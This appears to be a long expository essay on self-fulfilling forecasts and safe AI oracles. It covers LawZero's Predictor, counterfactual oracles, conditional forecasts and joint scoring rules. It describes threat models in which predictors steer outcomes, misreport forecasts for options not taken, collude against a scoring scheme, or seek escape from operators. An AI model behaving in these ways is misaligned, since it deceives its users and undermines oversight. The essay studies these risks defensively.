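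An honest forecaster can still cause harm. In the example of the newspaper and the bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. Training with a stop-gradient ends at 10% if the forecaster starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above, so it can still end in a run even though it doesn't favor one.

### The LawZero design

LawZero has incorporated the idea into the design of a whole system, with the Predictor at its centre. Bengio and colleagues write Q(y | x) for the probability the Predictor gives to a statement y in context x.

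Training uses a fixed dataset. An earlier step marks each record either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as something that somebody said. In an example from Fornasiere and colleagues, it is false that the Sun goes round the Earth, but true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. The marking matters for goals because people write to persuade, sell and coordinate, and a model that learns to continue their text also learns how they pursue their aims.

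The training target is a Bayesian posterior, which weights causal models of the world by a broad prior and by how well each one explains the dataset. The prior and the dataset determine each posterior probability, whatever happens after release. The training objective is zero only if the Predictor matches all of these probabilities.

The next requirement is *consequence-invariant training*, in which no signal depends on the real-world effects of releasing the model's answers. Bengio and colleagues apply this to the objective, the update rule and the choice between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The requirement is easy to break when choosing checkpoints. For example, a team could train ten copies on old records, release each for a month and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often. Every copy would have learned from fixed data, but the team's choice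 would depend on the effects of releasing the forecasts. The requirement also covers predicted effects, so training can't reward the model for consequences it only expects.

The Predictor still has to understand its influence, or it would make the dualist's mistakes. The design accounts for that influence by treating a released answer as an intervention, written do(answer = q), meaning that something outside the model sets the answer to q. This is the misprint test from the eclipse almanac. A reliable forecaster's announcement of a 90% chance of a bank run is evidence that the bank is in trouble. Setting the announcement to 90% by intervention changes what depositors will do but gives no evidence about the bank's reserves. So a do-statement may change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but never its beliefs about the past.

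The last step is the consistency condition,

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

under which a released answer must still be the Predictor's answer once its own effect has been counted. This is the fixed-point condition, and ordinary code outside the Predictor applies it. For the bank, the code could ask how likely a run would be if the newspaper published 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, and look for the figures that come back unchanged. If there are several, the code chooses by explicit rules that people can audit. If there are none, it can release the figure with the smallest gap.

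The outside code also has a guardrail. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The complete system therefore does choose between outcomes, but by rules that people can read.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of consequence-invariance, and one of their examples shows why they want it. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the predictor's forecast of it, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. A predictor could forecast 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above 10. Every forecast would be correct, and the predictor would drive the number from 0 to 10 in about twenty steps.

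The mathematical requirement is that training must not distinguish between futures that are mirror images as far as the past and the prior go. In the example, the mirror swaps up and down, so a predictor that respects the symmetry and forecasts a 75% chance of going up from −3 must forecast a 75% chance of going down from 3. The predictor that drives the number to 10 breaks the symmetry because it forecasts "up" in both places. But as the paper points out, a predictor that drives the number to 0 respects the symmetry, so the requirement gives no protection against it. How much protection the requirement gives elsewhere depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which nobody has worked out.

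### What the safety bound assumes

Even with no reward for steering, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor as one whose answers, after the guardrail has done its work, still raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, at any level of training loss, among randomly initialised networks with about that loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

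The proof takes a few lines, and the authors call it algebraic. The conclusion depends on whether R and C are small, and the authors give only informal arguments that they are.

The argument about R is that serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgments for each of them. If 1% of networks made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). The paper says that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Neural networks don't make independent mistakes, since a network that wrongly learned that a certain style of message is harmless could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. The paper counts such a systematic misreading as dangerous, but it argues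 that such misreadings are rare without demonstrating it.

The argument about C relies on consequence-invariance. Nothing in training directly rewards the dangerous networks, so training could favour them only if they happened to share a feature it rewards for other reasons. That seems right, but it leaves open how strong such accidental links are. The authors acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice, and that experiments could refute a claim that R is small but couldn't prove it.

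The bound does not cover harm from honest mistakes, misuse, adversarial queries, several Predictors interacting, or agents built on top of the Predictor. It measures risk by the posterior's own estimate, so it misses any hazard that the data don't reveal. It also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly. So far, the design is a list of requirements without a finished method for marking the records. It also starts from random weights, not from an existing language model, so the argument doesn't apply to current chatbots.

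### Which condition does the work

The case against the isolation view doesn't need the bound. It can be made with a table.

| | Trained on fixed records | Trained on the realised results of its own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast cannot affect its target** | Most weather models: no influence, no reward for using it | A weather model updated daily on its own successes and failures: a reward for scoring well, but no influence |
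| **Forecast can affect its target** | A model of bank runs trained on old cases and then frozen; LawZero's Predictor: influence, but no reward for using it | A video platform's model, rewarded for what viewers go on to watch: both influence and reward |

Weather models that learn from data mostly learn from archives of past weather. Those that compute the weather from physical equations have no training signal of this kind, and neither do eclipse tables. So the predictors usually cited as existence proofs all belong in the top left of the table, or next to it. They differ from the video platform's model in both training signal and isolation, and their good behaviour can't show which difference is responsible.

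The two views disagree only about the bottom left, the frozen model of bank runs. Someone who thinks isolation prevents steering expects this model to be at risk of steering, while someone who thinks the training signal causes steering expects it not to steer. Successful weather forecasts don't help settle the disagreement, and neither do the results about scoring rules, which assume a forecaster that maximises its score.

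The right-hand column also groups together two procedures that the 60% example separates. A model updated on its own results with a stop-gradient moves toward an honest fixed point, while a model updated by trial and error learns to steer. The top-right cell is therefore less safe than it looks. A weather model trained by trial and error to score well would have a clean record, but it might start to steer if its owners then asked it about bank runs. They could not foresee this from its weather forecasts and would have to know how it was trained.

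### Goals that training did not reward

Training can produce behavior that it doesn't reward. One commenter on Maxwell's post described a predictor that has somehow come to believe that the metal box on the desk makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The predictor is the box, though it doesn't need to know that. The box's owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how carefully the owner protects the records, which depends on the box's forecast. The predictor works out that the box would give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because people who distrust digital storage buy paper and paperclips. It gives that number, which turns out to be correct. The predictor was never rewarded for paperclips, but it made a false belief about itself true by acting on it.

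This requires a strange initial belief, and training on fixed records gives no obvious reason for that belief to form. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more general version of the problem in the same thread. A very capable Bayesian predictor weighs many hypotheses, some of which may describe intelligent agents with aims of their own. Such an agent could predict accurately until it had gained enough weight, then make one false prediction designed to cause something irreversible. The predictor would lower the hypothesis's weight afterwards, but too late to prevent the result.

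Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one. If the evidence pointed to a hidden agent, an honest predictor would assign a high probability to harm from that agent, and the guardrail would block more answers. If an optimiser forms in the network's weights, they argue, the bound still applies, because bad answers would have to be coordinated whatever their source, and coordination is rare. So the reply is only as strong as the case that R and C are small. Removing the reward for steering closes the most obvious route to a steering predictor but doesn't rule out others. A network might well develop general-purpose planning because planning helps it predict people who plan.

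### Retraining on data the predictor has shaped

LawZero keeps the dataset fixed during a training run. Later runs may use a larger dataset that includes what happened after the earlier model's answers came out, recorded like any other observation. No run rewards a model for its effects, but those effects still end up in the data for later runs.

In another comment, Kosoy describes a machine that predicts either A or B on each round. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The machine assumes that its predictions have no effect. It tries only to learn how often each outcome occurs, and it predicts each one at random with the frequency it has learned. If it currently predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so it learns to predict B slightly more often. If engineers retrained it after each batch using only that batch, the share of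 A predictions would shrink by 1% each time and halve after about 69 batches. Eventually it would predict B every time.

A small difference in how reliably the two prophecies fulfil themselves is enough, even though the machine has no goal, doesn't know it has any influence, and receives no reward for using it. Demski made a related point about a person who often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to do it. The machine learns which habits the person is most likely to follow when it predicts them, the person becomes more regular, and the pair end up behaving as though something were optimising for predictability.

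This doesn't refute the narrow form of the view, since no model in the series chooses its answers for their effects. But it means that "trained on fixed data" describes only a single run, and that a series of such runs can drift in a direction that nobody chose. Engineers could guard against this drift by recording which observations followed a released answer, though they would still have to work out how much of each observation the answer caused.

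### Selection by customers

A developer can keep the consequences of forecasts out of its training, but its customers can still choose between developers by results. If they keep only the predictors that score well, they carry out the trial and error that the developer avoided.

How much this matters depends on the feedback. Suppose one firm's predictor says 60% in the 60% example and a rival's says 80%, at a feedback strength of 0.4. The rival has the better average score, but single scores vary so much that a customer would need about 5,500 forecasts from each firm for the gap to reach two standard errors. A customer would need only about 60 forecasts to notice that the rival's 80% events happen 68% of the time. So a customer who checks calibration will catch the steering predictor long before a customer who compares scores learns to prefer it.

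With stronger feedback this protection fails. In the earlier case where a forecast of 0% nearly makes itself true, the steering forecaster scores far better than the honest one, and its forecasts are almost exactly right. A customer would quickly and reasonably conclude that it was the better forecaster. Customers may also choose on other grounds, such as whether they like the answers, and that pressure can take effect without thousands of forecasts.

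### Everything as prediction

A sceptic might say that "predictor" is only a label, since it can be applied to so many systems. A video platform's recommender predicts clicks, a chess program predicts which move leads to a win, and a chatbot predicts the next word even after developers have trained it on human ratings. If all of these are predictors, being a predictor can't be what keeps a system free of goals.

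Defenders of the training-signal view can agree, because it classifies systems by where their training signal came from, not by what their outputs look like. On this view, a chatbot trained on human ratings differs from the same network trained on a fixed body of text, because the ratings reward answers for their effect on the people who read them.

The sceptic has a better point about how people could use a predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue that their Predictor would keep the information needed to predict text one word at a time, as a language model does. Anyone could then ask it what a skilled strategist would say next, act on the answer, and ask again. The resulting system would pursue the strategist's goals, although the Predictor has none. They accept this and limit their claim to the Predictor itself, which is why they want to restrict what users can ask. No way of training the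 Predictor could replace that restriction.

### Learning what an unreleased answer would do

The consistency condition requires the Predictor to model how the world would respond to answers that nobody has released. It isn't obvious that the Predictor could learn this from any fixed set of records.

Suppose a bank has always given applicants with a certain history a default risk of 30%, and 34% of them have defaulted. The score may have no effect, in which case their risk is 34% whatever the bank predicts. Or a higher score may lead to higher interest and so more defaults, with a feedback strength of 0.5, in which case their risk is 19% plus half the score. Both accounts fit the records, but the score that stays correct after release is 34% on the first and 38% on the second. More data of this kind would not show which account is right, because the bank gave every such applicant the same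 score.

In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Frances Ding and Yixin Wang identified conditions under which records can reveal the effect of a prediction. One is that the predictions contained some randomness, so similar people received different scores. Another is that the scores came in coarse categories, so two nearly identical applicants could fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. It can also help if the deployed model was more complicated than the real link between people's features and their outcomes, because its predictions then vary in ways that the features alone don't explain. Where a condition holds, ordinary supervised learning with the old prediction as an extra input can recover the effect. This only works if organisations record their predictions as well as the outcomes, and they often don't.

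LawZero proposes training the Predictor on do-statements drawn from small causal models. It also proposes setting up toy situations in which a forecast affects its target and adding the results to the dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues say evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is still an open problem.

This problem seems hard. Randomising the released answers would mean publishing some that are deliberately wrong, which might be tolerable for film recommendations but not for forecasts of bank runs. Existing records show how people responded to pollsters, central banks and credit bureaus, but not how they respond to a machine that everybody consults and that is nearly always right. Bengio and colleagues require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past one, so the Predictor would have to assume that people will treat it much as they treated earlier forecasters.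 That assumption would become less accurate as people came to trust the Predictor more.

The ban on consequence signals also means that if the Predictor misjudges its influence here, its errors can't be used to correct it until the next training run. A Predictor that modeled the bank's scores as having no effect would release 34%, and by its own estimates that answer would satisfy the consistency condition. If the feedback strength was actually 0.5, 36% of those applicants would default.

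## The view that isolation can be rebuilt by changing the question

The bank that gave its applicants a 34% risk had to predict how many of them would default after receiving that score. Several researchers propose asking a slightly different question, either what would happen if nobody read the answer, or what would happen under each way people might react, with a separate forecast for each. In both versions, the answer should no longer affect whatever determines its score, so even a system that maximises its score would gain nothing by steering the outcome. The drawback is that users get an answer to a slightly different question from the one they asked.

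### Hiding some of the answers

In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, deliberately assume an oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent, cares only about its reward, and would get the largest reward by escaping its operators' control. They also assume that at least one of the answers it could give would eventually lead to its release.

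Switching an oracle off before anyone reads its answer removes its reason to manipulate readers, but also its reason to give a useful answer. The *counterfactual oracle* removes only the first. After it answers, a random event with a small probability hides the answer from everyone for good. In that case, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule. If the event doesn't occur, the oracle shuts down with zero reward before people read the answer.

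The oracle can therefore earn something only when nobody reads what it wrote. In that case the chance of the event is the same whatever it wrote. The response function is flat, the steering term is zero, and the best answer is an honest estimate of the chance of the event *given that nobody reads the estimate*. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as two copies of the world:

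```
World where people read the answer:   answer ---> outcome     (no score)

World where nobody reads it:          answer      outcome ---> score

|                       ^

+-----------------------+
```

The upper copy still has an arrow from answer to outcome, but no score depends on that outcome. A forum post gives the machine-learning version in its title, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The predictor trains only on the hidden cases, never on answers that people read. The design therefore also satisfies those who think the training signal is what matters.

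### A hiding rate of 1%

Suppose a newspaper asks such an oracle about one bank every day and hides 1% of the answers. The oracle still has the same incentive to be accurate, since only accuracy in the hidden cases is rewarded. But learning is very slow, because the newspaper gets only three or four scored answers a year. After 10,000 questions it would have about 100, and if each of those events had a 60% chance, the share that happened would typically differ from 60% by about five points. Reducing that error to one point takes 2,400 scored answers, or more than 650 years of daily questions.

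The design lets many questions share one hiding event, so the newspaper could ask about 500 banks at once. The benefit is limited because the same day's news affects all the banks. Raising the hiding rate to 50% would help more, but it would hide half the answers.

The newspaper also can't replace a hidden answer by asking a second oracle. The first oracle could foresee this, and its best answer would then be a forecast for a world that had read the second one. Other people's oracles cause the same problem. If two newspapers each hide 1% of their answers independently, both hide an answer on the same day only about once in 10,000 days. On nearly all the days when one oracle's answer is hidden, and therefore counts, the public has read the other's.

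Even a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle can give its readers wrong forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the profits run from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If people see it, a company makes 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from cases where the forecast was hidden, and its error fell to zero on those cases but not on the public ones. For a company that would make 6 with the forecast hidden, it forecast 6, and the company made 7.8 when the forecast was public. A forecast of 10.5 would have stayed correct after publication, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

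Whether the miss matters depends on why people asked. An investor who relied on 6 would have sold too cheaply. Someone asking about a coming disaster would be pleased if the warning turned out wrong, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that forecasts of risks ought to be self-defeating. It also describes an oracle whose erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model of the world it uses to work out its answer, so nobody has to hide real answers. But if people read every real answer, the outcomes never show directly what would have happened if an answer had gone unread.

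The automatic system must also be able to check the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody still gives the treatment and records the result when the answer happens to be hidden.

### Short lists of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, doesn't hide anything but may only choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". The restriction limits what the oracle can do to its readers, but Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that it doesn't isolate the answer from the outcome.

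The earlier example of the newspaper and the bank run shows the weakness. A run follows 94.6% of the time if the newspaper prints that one is certain, and no run follows 91.9% of the time if it prints that one is impossible. So an oracle that can only say "yes" or "no", and is rewarded for being right, says "yes" and causes the run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore restrict the questions as well. A safe question is "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still best once the oracle has spoken. With the worst questions, the oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it. Telling safe questions from unsafe ones requires some knowledge of how readers will react, which the counterfactual oracle doesn't need.

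Splitting a question between oracles is also risky. Suppose the operators trust any five-bit message, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. If they ask two oracles for five bits each and can only check the halves together, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The operators can avoid this only if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

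### Asking a language model about a world without it

Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Treutlein and Hudson, consider similar remedies for language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They imagine using a language model purely as a predictor. Users give it observations, such as the opening of a news article from next year, and it predicts how the text continues.

The model learned from old text that its own predictions never affected, so training rewarded it neither for taking its influence into account nor for ignoring it. What the model does once its predictions start to affect outcomes depends on how it generalises. The authors don't claim that such models will generally try to maximise accuracy, but they think this is plausible enough to plan for.

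Users can't rely on their own judgement to filter out bad prophecies. If the model predicts that a share price will fall, each shareholder does better by selling, even though all of them would prefer the price to rise. And if people acted only on predictions they liked, optimising the model for accuracy would favour predictable futures that seem good to readers, who are poor judges of distant and complicated futures.

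The obvious remedy is to ask for a prediction about a world in which nobody reads the model's output. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange has happened, perhaps that a deceptive AI has taken over. Predicting text from such a world would be dangerous. A better version has people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and asks for a prediction about the case in which it produces that number. This is the counterfactual oracle again. Chance determines whether the output is ignored, although the model might still treat the number as a sign that somebody had tampered with the generator.

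*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers other predictors a more serious problem. Even if nobody reads this model's output, other models may predict what it would have said, and people will read those predictions. The paper concludes that the question must describe a world without powerful AI. A forecast for such a world becomes less useful as real banks and depositors rely more on AI.

Restricting the model to questions about the past also has problems. Its predictions can't affect events that have already happened, provided it treats them as past. But engineers must either limit it to the short period between its last training data and its construction, or ask about a past that differs from the one in its training data. In both cases, it may treat its own existence as fixed and predict events that lead to its being built.

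### The objection that readers have read the answer

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, rejects asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. Anyone who has the answer has read it, so the premise is false, and if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a world other than the actual one. He adds that people consult an oracle because they want it to influence them. In his view, the danger lies in the choice between several self-fulfilling answers.

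Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Any of 10%, 80% or 90% would become correct if announced. His oracle reports a set of probabilities rather than choosing one. The set must contain exactly the chances that could result if readers acted on all of it, any part of it, or no answer at all, and it must be the smallest set that does.

In the example, the chance of success is 40% if the oracle declines to answer. Announcing 40% would discourage people and lower it to about 31%, announcing 31% would lower it to about 23%, and so on down to 10%. The oracle's answer is "10% to 40%" if it may only report intervals and if announcing an interval never produces a chance of success outside those produced by announcing the single numbers in it. The interval leaves out 80% and 90% because a series of announcements that starts from silence never reaches them. A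 variant that includes every self-fulfilling figure gives "10% to 90%", which favors none of them but tells the founder very little.

Heitzig's rule would let LawZero's outside code break ties between fixed points without discretion. But it requires an estimate of how people would react to every range the oracle might announce, and outcomes only show how they reacted to the range it did announce. Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

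### A forecast for each reaction

Another way to change the question is to ask for a *conditional forecast*. This gives a separate probability of the outcome under each possible reaction, such as each policy a government might adopt, without predicting which reaction will occur. Climate scientists do this when they project global temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij) illustrates the advantage with Covid. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. The outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. A forecast of 90% therefore prevents the outbreak, and a forecast of 30% lets it happen. The response function jumps from 1 to 0 at 50% and never meets the diagonal, so no single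 forecast can be right.

A forecaster can instead say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Policymakers who want to avoid an outbreak then impose distancing, but the forecast is right whether or not they do.

This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the policy. The paper calls the outcome *forecast-invariant* if its chance under each policy is the same whatever the forecaster publishes. It proves that a causal graph guarantees this when every path leading from the forecast to the outcome goes through the policy, and the policy and the outcome have no hidden common cause. If either condition fails, some system with the same causal graph has no correct conditional forecast.

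The reason for ruling out a hidden common cause is less obvious. Suppose a central bank lends to a struggling bank either because a forecast alarmed it or because its inspectors found something bad. If it lends after a reassuring forecast, the inspectors probably found a problem, whereas if it lends after an alarming one, they may have found nothing. Banks that receive loans will therefore fail more often after reassuring forecasts, even though the forecasts had no direct effect on them. No single figure for "the chance of failure if the central bank lends" is right after both kinds of forecast.

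If the outcome is forecast-invariant and every reaction keeps occurring, retraining once on past records is enough to find the correct forecast. That forecast is performatively stable. It is also performatively optimal if forecasts are judged only by their error, as a correct forecast of a comet's path would be.

### Lying about the option not taken

The correct forecast now exists, but ordinary scoring rules may not reward it. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A user chooses between two projects, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance, and takes whichever has the higher forecast. The paper uses the negative of the quadratic penalty as the score, so higher is better.

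An honest forecaster reports that two projects have a 50% and a 25% chance of success. The user picks the first, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25, because a 50% chance is the hardest to predict. A dishonest forecaster reports 20% and 25% for the same projects. The user picks the second, which halves their chance of success but raises the forecaster's expected score to about −0.19. The forecast for the chosen project is accurate, and no outcome will ever contradict the false one, because nobody will carry out that project.

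The earlier case in which a forecaster gained by saying 40% for both situations is even worse, because there the false figure concerns the situation that occurs. The paper proves that this can happen with a very wide class of scores. The only requirement is that some slightly wrong forecast of an easy event scores better than an honest forecast of a hard one, which is true of both the quadratic and logarithmic scores. For any such score, events can react to the forecast in such a way that a forecaster who reports the truth, or something close to it, gets the hard event, while one who misreports by the right amount gets the easy event and scores better.

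The theorem covers all the ways people might react, including contrived ones, so it doesn't show that honesty fails in any particular case. But a forecaster's employer rarely knows which reactions to rule out.

### Two repairs

The first repair rewards the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the user. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the honest forecaster in the example has an expected reward of 0.5 and the dishonest one 0.25. This alone would reward any forecast that leads to the right choice, however inaccurate, so Boeken and colleagues add a small accuracy bonus. The bonus is smaller than the smallest gap in value between any two options, so it can't change which option is best for the forecaster. With a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − the quadratic penalty), the expected rewards become 0.65 for the honest forecaster and about 0.41 for the dishonest one.

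This works if the user can state the value of every outcome and knows the smallest gap. But it makes the forecaster favor some futures over others. By the test in *The Scientist AI*, such a forecaster has a goal, although the goal is the user's. Anyone who wanted to keep a predictor without goals therefore loses it under this repair.

The second repair charges only for the forecaster's error. Only the uncertainty term in the quadratic penalty makes it worth steering towards easy events, but nobody can separate that term from the error after a single event. After two independent events with the same chance, it is possible. In that case the paper's formula amounts to multiplying the two errors together:

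(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

The expected value of this product is (p − q)². If the forecast is right, each error averages zero and so does their product, however uncertain the events are. The forecaster who said 40% for both situations now has an expected penalty of 0.0225, while an honest forecaster's is zero.

But the forecaster who said 20% and 25% also has an expected penalty of zero, because the false figure was never tested. The formula therefore removes the incentive to lie without giving the forecaster a reason to be honest. It also needs at least two independent cases for each reaction that occurs, all under the same forecast, and a bank fails only once. Using several banks doesn't solve this if they tend to fail together, because the expected product then includes that tendency and the forecaster can again gain by steering.

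In 2011, Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy for lies that go untested. The user chooses at random, with some chance of taking each option, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the option chosen. If an option taken 1% of the time comes up, its score is multiplied by 100, so the forecaster can't gain by making the option rarer. The user must know the exact probabilities and be willing to take even terrible options occasionally.

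### Predictors in competition

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes the uncertainty term by using a second forecaster. His example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A single forecaster scores best by predicting exactly 70% for these patients. That forecast is twenty points too low, and it ensures that they get no extra care and 90% of them die.

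Conditional forecasts don't solve this if there is only one predictor. If an honest predictor reports a 90% risk without care and a 20% risk with it, the patient gets care and the expected quadratic penalty is 0.16. If the predictor instead reports 90% and 95%, care looks harmful, the patient goes without it, and the expected penalty is only 0.09. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with one predictor, no score that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the user ends up with the best option.

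Hudson asks at least two predictors and gives each one its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The total is always zero. With two predictors and the quadratic score, the first one's expected result is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The event's uncertainty is in both scores, so it cancels when the scores are compared. Neither predictor gains from an easy event, because the event is just as easy for its rival. Scoring one forecaster on one event can't remove this uncertainty.

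Honesty about the chosen option is then clearly best, but the hospital also needs a rule for using two sets of forecasts. In Hudson's main version, it takes the most favourable forecast for each option and picks the option that looks best. If both predictors claim that care is harmful, both get zero. Either can do better by switching to the honest 20%, because the hospital then provides care and the honest predictor gains 0.5625 at the other's expense. If one predictor wrongly claims that untreated patients do well, the hospital leaves them untreated, and the other predictor gains by having told the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where no predictor would gain by changing only its own, the user takes the best option and all the forecasts for it are honest.

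He also proves that any score that treats all outcomes, options and predictors alike, and makes honesty optimal whatever the user's preferences, must have this zero-sum form, apart from an added amount that the predictor can't affect. The theorem doesn't cover Boeken and colleagues' two repairs, because one values some outcomes above others and the other needs repeated cases. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. In comments on his post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, he doubts that training only on data that predictions can't affect would produce incentives that generalise as intended.

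Forecasts for options not taken remain a weak point. Predictors have no reason to lie about them, and a rival can exploit a drastic lie, but small errors go unpunished. If the user always chose an option on which the predictors disagree, full honesty would be the only equilibrium. But real forecasts always differ a little, so the user would choose options almost regardless of their merits. Randomising works better, and unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, the user only has to randomise among options that would be acceptable if the truth were known.

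The list of options must also be detailed. Hudson describes a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish, which lets the predictors influence which dish the diner orders. Long lists are manageable because the user can compare one half of the list with the other, then repeat this on the winning half. A million options take about 20 comparisons.

### Collusion and unequal knowledge

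Predictors in a zero-sum contest neither gain nor lose as a group by steering, since their scores always add up to zero. Two predictors that both call care harmful each score zero, just as two honest ones would, and the only thing that deters them is the 0.5625 that each could win by deviating alone. That is enough if predictors care only about their own scores, but it might not be if they shared another aim, such as the escape that Armstrong and O'Rourke worry about.

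Cooperation among predictors can also help. If the user averages three or more forecasts, the predictors may all understate the best option, and no single one can raise the average enough to correct it. The preprint of the paper, Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), proves that predictors forecast honestly again if they can act in groups, because all the others together can outweigh a dishonest one and profit by doing so.

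Unequal knowledge is harder to deal with, since the theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Suppose two predictors agree that project A has a 50% chance of success. Project B has a 20% chance, but only the first predictor knows this, and the second thinks it is 50%. The user averages their forecasts. If both report what they believe, A gets 50% and B gets 35%, so the user picks A and both predictors score zero. If the first predictor reports 0% for A, A's average drops to 25% and the user picks B. The first predictor then beats its rival by 0.09, because it has steered the user to the worse project, where its rival knows less.

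A rival that suspected this might adjust its forecasts, and nobody has worked out where that would lead. In his progress reports on the funding site Manifund, Hudson describes solving this problem as the one result he hoped for and didn't get. He thinks a theoretical solution is unlikely to exist without unrealistic assumptions. His workaround is to run the same model twice with different parts randomly switched off, so that both versions have the same information. In his small experiments, unequal information did no damage. But two versions of one model seem the most likely pair to collude, since each can expect the other to reason as it does.

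### One bank under each scheme

Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if the central bank stays out and a 5% chance if it lends, and the central bank will stay out unless something alarms it. LawZero's Predictor would have to estimate how likely the bank is to fail once that estimate is public. This requires a model of the whole reaction to the estimate, which is more than the other schemes need.

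| Scheme | Question about the bank | What its designers must know about the reaction | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | How likely is failure if nobody reads this? | Nothing, if hidden answers stay hidden and no other oracle replaces them | Accuracy once they have read the answer; some answers altogether |
| Limited-answer oracle | Will it fail, yes or no? | Whether speaking changes which answer is best | Probabilities and detail |
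| Set of probabilities | Which range holds up after people have read it? | The reaction to silence and to every possible range | Precision |
| Conditional forecast from one predictor | How likely is failure if the central bank lends, and if it doesn't? | Every route from forecast to failure | A forecast of what will actually happen; honesty, unless a repair applies |
| Conditional forecasts from competing predictors | The same | The same, and that the predictors know equally much and don't collude | A forecast of what will actually happen |

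The counterfactual oracle puts the risk at 30%. If the central bank reads this and lends, the risk falls to 5%, and the forecast has served its purpose despite being wrong. The conditional forecasts are more useful to the central bank because they show how much difference a loan would make. In this case even a single predictor has no incentive to misreport, since the better option is also easier to predict. Competition between predictors is needed only where the better option is harder to predict, as in intensive care.

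But depositors can read the forecasts too. If "30% without a loan" frightens them into withdrawing their money, the forecast has affected the bank other than through the central bank's decision, and the guarantee of a correct conditional forecast no longer holds. Forecasters could add the depositors' behaviour to the conditions and give the chance of failure for each share of deposits withdrawn. Those forecasts could be isolated from the outcome, and predictors could give them honestly. But they would leave out whether the depositors will withdraw, which is what most readers wanted to know.

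## The view that a predictor without goals can still settle the outcome

A predictor that favours no outcome, gains nothing by influencing events and publishes only forecasts that prove correct can still cause a bank to fail by publishing a forecast. This can happen when several forecasts would each come true if released. Since all of them would be accurate, accuracy doesn't determine which one is published. That depends instead on the figure the forecaster started from, the order of a calculation, or a rule that somebody wrote. People who hold this view can accept everything in the earlier sections about steering. They argue that a predictor that doesn't steer still has effects, and that a good record of accuracy won't show whether those effects were good or avoidable.

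### One bank, two opening forecasts

In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a run after a forecast p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct once depositors have read them. Suppose a newspaper has no theory about its readers. Each month it looks at how often runs happened at banks like this one and publishes that share as the next month's forecast. Suppose also that there are enough such banks for the share to match the true chance.

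| Months of republishing | Opening forecast 55% | Opening forecast 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 88.7% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 89.9% |

The banks, the depositors and the newspaper's method are the same in both columns. Only the opening figure differs, yet one newspaper ends up correctly reporting that runs are rare and the other correctly reporting that they are almost certain.

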